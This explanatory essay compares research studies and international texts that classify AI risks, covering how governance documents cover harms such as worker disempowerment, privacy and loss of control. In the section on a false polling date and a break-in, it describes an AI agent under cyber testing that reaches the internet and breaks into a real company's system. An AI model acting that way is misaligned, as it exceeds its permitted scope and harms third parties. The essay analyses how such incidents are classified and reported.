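Several research teams have tried to measure which harms governments and companies neglect. They read dozens or hundreds of documents and record which harms from a single list each document covers. The studies that look at harms to workers mostly find little coverage of them. Many of the studies' other conclusions depend on which documents the researchers chose and how finely they divided up the harms.

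### 314 categories from 24 policies

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* takes its categories from 24 government and company policies rather than academic papers. Eight are government policies (two from the EU, one from the United States and five from China). The other 16 are policies in which nine AI developers set out what users may not do.

The researchers read every line without using a language model and merged items that meant the same thing. For example, OpenAI barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a professional's review, while Google barred the unlicensed practice of any profession, including accounting. The researchers recorded legal, medical and financial advice as risks that both policies cover, and accounting as a separate risk that only Google names. This produced 314 detailed categories, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four: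 system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

The total of 314 categories depends a lot on the counting method. Combining each kind of privacy violation with each kind of sensitive data gave 72 categories, and combining discriminatory acts with 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, gave another 60. Counting privacy and discrimination once each would have given a total of 184.

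No company's policy covered the disempowerment of workers, although the October 2023 US executive order on AI did. (President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.) Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically prohibited non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI covered attempts to discourage people from voting.

Government policies omitted more risks than company policies did. They tended to name broad risks and leave out specific ones, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm. The EU's two laws, including their non-binding recitals, mentioned 23 of the 45 mid-level categories, but the AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven. The researchers concluded that governments could add requirements without burdening companies that already prohibit the uses in question.

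The point about rules for users is fair, but a ban in the terms of service is no evidence that a company prevents the harm. The study also can't show how companies treat loss of control, because it excluded their safety frameworks, and no user violates a usage policy when an AI agent breaks into a business that nobody told it to attack.

### From research lists to 1,000 documents

Slattery and colleagues started from other researchers' lists. Their scheme by cause records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the system's release. Their scheme by effect has seven domains, which contain the 24 subdomains:

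- discrimination and toxic content;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- malicious actors and misuse;
- human-computer interaction;
- socioeconomic and environmental harm;
- safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it. In an edition based on 65 lists, they attributed 41% of the risks to AI systems and 39% to people. They coded about 62% as arising after release and 13% before. These figures show how researchers write about risks and don't measure how often harm occurs.

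The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, then worked with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to apply the effect-based scheme to laws and policies. CSET helps to run AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents. In a pilot that CSET describes, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. It chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. By April 2026 the total had passed 1,000, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

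For each subdomain, the model scored a document 1 for no coverage, 2 for a brief mention and 3 for a clear description of specific measures, typically at least a paragraph long. The subdomains covered in the most documents were the security of AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. The fewest documents covered the welfare of AI systems, risks from interactions between AI systems, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm.

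Governance failure's high ranking is doubtful. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to record coverage of this risk wherever a document uses governance-related language. Nearly every law sets up a committee or an inspector, but under the scoring rules, a passage that does so counts only if it describes how oversight might fail.

Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal. The six pilot documents also came from American jurisdictions, so the pilot did not test the model on a treaty or a summit declaration.

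In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) deal with the imbalance by studying only the 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The table compares some of their results with those from the 65 research lists.

| Subdomain | Share of research lists that cover it | Share of federal documents that mention it | Share of those mentions with detailed measures |
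|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 37% | 49% | 22% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 38% | 27% |
| Privacy | 59% | 27% | 26% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 13% | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 6% | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 6% | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 5% | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 3% | 5% |

The federal percentages would be lower even if Congress neglected nothing, because a typical bill deals with one subject while a research list usually aims to be complete. The order of the risks is more informative than the percentages. Researchers list inequality and worse jobs slightly more often than weak security, but federal documents mention security about nine times as often as inequality and jobs. For every subdomain, fewer than half of the documents that mention it cover it in detail.

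Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts, who rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks. In each of the seven domains, finance appears in fewer than 30% of the documents. AGORA mostly leaves out general laws, which regulate banks heavily, so this doesn't prove that banks escape regulation. The 684 documents also include proposals that never became law, so the study measures how much attention a sector gets, not how well it is protected.

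### An average of 0.64 out of 3

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies against 29 risks. A document received 0 for not mentioning a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Alignment and control scored highest, at 1.04, and economic risks scored lowest, at 0.30.

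The ranking broadly fits the other studies, but the figure of 0.64 deserves little weight. Franklin chose the documents, listed the risks and assigned the scores, and did not report having a second scorer check the scores. A score of 3 requires enforcement, which voluntary texts lack almost by definition, so a sample with many declarations and company policies could never score close to 3.

Franklin's scores also seem inconsistent. Franklin gives Anthropic's policy an average of 2.3 on alignment and control, which would require at least one 3, but writes that no company document scored 3 on any individual risk. Franklin published the excerpts behind the scores and invited corrections, so readers can check them.

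### Studies with fewer American documents

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, including the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Only 22% of the provisions identified were in binding law. Prohibitions addressed uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Most of these jurisdictions therefore have little domestic law that applies to a category such as "offensive cyber capabilities", even where the government has endorsed that category at a summit.

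In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) looked for what international bodies count as successful AI and found 157 concepts in 13 texts. Eight of the texts came from the EU, and the others came from bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher coded six of the texts by hand, and software looked for recurring topics in all 13. Much of this material states goals, so researchers who want to count harms must first restate those goals as harms.

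A narrower scheme can also show differences between texts that a broad one misses. *The Gender Code* (2025) found that global AI texts treat gender-based harm inconsistently. Slattery and colleagues' scheme has no separate entry for gender, so much of that variation would be lost within the category "unfair discrimination".

The studies agree most on work-related risks, which they found get little coverage. Company usage policies omitted the disempowerment of workers, few federal documents mentioned worse jobs, and Franklin's lowest scores were for economic risks. The studies disagree most on loss of control, which is in the group of risks Franklin found best covered but appears in only about 6% of federal documents and barely features in *AIR 2024*. All three results could be right, because Franklin chose documents relevant to frontier AI, Hung and colleagues studied every kind of federal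 AI document, and *AIR 2024* relied heavily on rules for users.

### Ten harms in eight international texts

A small table is easier to check than a score for 1,000 documents. In the table below, "N" means the text names the harm or a danger that leads directly to it, "I" means a reader can infer the harm from a value, a general duty or a related subject, and a dash means neither.

| Harm | OECD Principles, 2024 version | UNESCO, 2021 | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Bletchley, 2023 | Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | AI Safety Report, 2026 | G7 ministers, 2026 |
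|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | – | I | N | I | – | N | N | N |
| Cyber-attack | I | I | N | I | I | N | N | N |
| Loss of control | I | I | I | N | I | N | N | – |
| Disinformation or manipulation | N | N | N | N | I | N | N | I |
| Damage to democracy | I | I | N | – | N | N | I | – |
| Discrimination | N | N | N | N | N | N | – | – |
| Loss of privacy | N | N | N | N | N | N | – | N |
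| Harm to children | – | N | N | – | N | N | N | N |
| Job losses | N | N | – | – | – | I | N | I |
| Environmental damage | I | N | N | – | – | N | – | I |

No harm is named in every text in the table. Privacy comes closest, with seven texts, while biological and chemical weapons are named in four. Ranking harms by how many texts name them would therefore put privacy well above these weapons, but the EU code includes the weapons, and not privacy, among its four specified systemic risks.

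The marks also don't show how fully each text addresses a harm. The Hiroshima code mentions children only as a subject for research, outside its list of seven risks. The G7 (2026) ministers mention threats to privacy only in connection with minors.

Some marks are debatable. The Bletchley Declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology but does not name any attack, so both rows have an I. A more generous coder would give each an N, and weapons would then have five Ns. Because the table is small, a few such decisions could easily reorder its rows.

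### A false polling date and a break-in

Suppose someone clones a mayor's voice two days before an election and phones 40,000 voters to say the vote has moved to the following week. In a separate case, a company tests an AI agent's hacking skills on a simulated network, but the agent reaches the internet and enters a real company's system, as happened several times in 2026.

| Text | The phone calls | The break-in |
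|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles | Disinformation | Security and safety |
| UNESCO | Disinformation | Safety, security and human oversight |
| Hiroshima code | Threat to democratic values | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Bletchley Declaration | Intentional misuse | Unintended issue of control |
| Council of Europe treaty | Democracy | Reliability, or privacy if the agent copies personal data |
| EU code | Harmful manipulation, if the code covers the model | Loss of control and cyber offence |
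| AI Safety Report | Malicious use | Malfunction |
| G7 ministers, 2026 | Content that deceives people | Design flaw, at most |

The break-in is harder to place because its category depends on intent. The International AI Safety Report puts cyber-attacks under malicious use, but nobody in the test meant any harm. The report's narrow definition of loss of control probably doesn't fit either, so reliability is the closest remaining heading. If a criminal had told the same agent to enter the same system, the case would be classified as a cyber-attack, even if the victim's losses were identical.

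Slattery and colleagues' scheme for classifying risks by cause has a similar difficulty. It defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The agent may have predicted that it would get in, but its testers did not, so two coders could reasonably disagree about whether the risk was intentional. They might also disagree about timing if the company was testing a model it had already released.

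Outside the EU, reclassifying either case would not change any company's legal duties, because the other texts are not binding or, like the Council of Europe treaty, not yet in force.

In the EU, the classification matters much more. If the caller used a program that only copies voices, the EU code doesn't apply, because the program isn't a general-purpose model. The AI Act's high-risk rules on elections probably don't apply either if the maker sells the program for audiobooks. The caller would still have to label the recording as a deepfake, which someone trying to mislead voters is unlikely to do.

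If the caller instead used one of the most capable general-purpose models, and its developer had signed the code, the developer should already have assessed the risk of harmful manipulation. The developer could still argue that 40,000 people in one city are not a "large population", because the code gives no number.

The break-in involves two specified risks, both of which a signatory must already have assessed. The signatory may also have to report the incident, within five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach. The company might claim the exemption in Article 2 of the AI Act for testing before a model reaches the market. That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a regulator would have to decide whether a simulation with an accidental internet connection counts as real-world testing.

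If the agent had tried to log in and failed, the attempt might not have been reportable. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the AI Act with California's SB 53 that found no duty to report near misses. This gap removes useful evidence about loss of control, because a failed attempt may reveal as much about the agent as a successful one.

### Would a shared taxonomy help?

Slattery and colleagues argue that a shared reference would reduce confusion over words such as "privacy" and help sectors and countries coordinate. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, also point to the lack of shared descriptive concepts. If one country records a break-in as a cyber-attack and another records it as a failed test, nobody can add up their figures.

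Differences between lists also cost organisations money. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among officials and other experts in April 2026. Some participants said that organisations spend effort reconciling overlapping obligations when they could be improving their practices, and that small organisations and public bodies suffer most. A ten-person firm that sells software to hospitals, for example, probably can't employ people to describe one risk in three vocabularies, as a large developer can.

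Critics of harmonisation worry that governments would agree only on the weakest list acceptable to all of them. For instance, if governments had adopted the 2026 G7 declaration as a common standard, the list would have omitted discrimination.

A shared label can also hide a political dispute, as "disinformation" did at Bletchley. *AIR 2024* found "disrupting social order", which includes subverting state authority, only in Chinese regulations and the policies of Chinese companies. Rules against discouraging people from voting fitted European and American approaches better. If one heading covered both, a government could present censorship as compliance with an international standard. Tanner and colleagues quote a participant who warned against treating contested policy choices as technical necessities and preferred compatible rules to identical ones.

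A treaty that adopted a fixed taxonomy would also soon need revising. The MIT repository drew on 43 lists when it opened in August 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), and on 74 by its 2026 edition.

Several groups are therefore linking lists without replacing them. *GAF-Guard* (2025) describes Risk Atlas Nexus, free software that matches entries in risk lists from IBM, MIT and the American standards agency NIST. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) presents a tool that shows risks, recorded incidents and governance documents side by side. Participants in the April discussion suggested "maps" between national frameworks, the Hiroshima code and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A firm that complied with one could use the maps to see how far it had satisfied the others.

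These links work best for matching names. They can pair OpenAI's category for AI self-improvement with Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but a fivefold speed-up is still different from a doubling. Comparing the two companies' results would require a common measurement as well as a common label.

In May 2026, the G7 ministers planned talks on comparing risk assessments, which address part of that problem, but they set no deadline for a common method. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so the work will then depend partly on a government that has been narrowing its own list of AI risks.

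A shared vocabulary would be most useful, and least controversial, for recording incidents. Participants in the April discussion wanted common terms that distinguish near misses from failures. An incident record could list who acted, the system involved, any intent and the resulting damage, and each government could then classify the case under its own categories. An election authority and a telephone regulator could both use the record of the mayor's cloned voice, even if one classified it as disinformation and the other as fraud.
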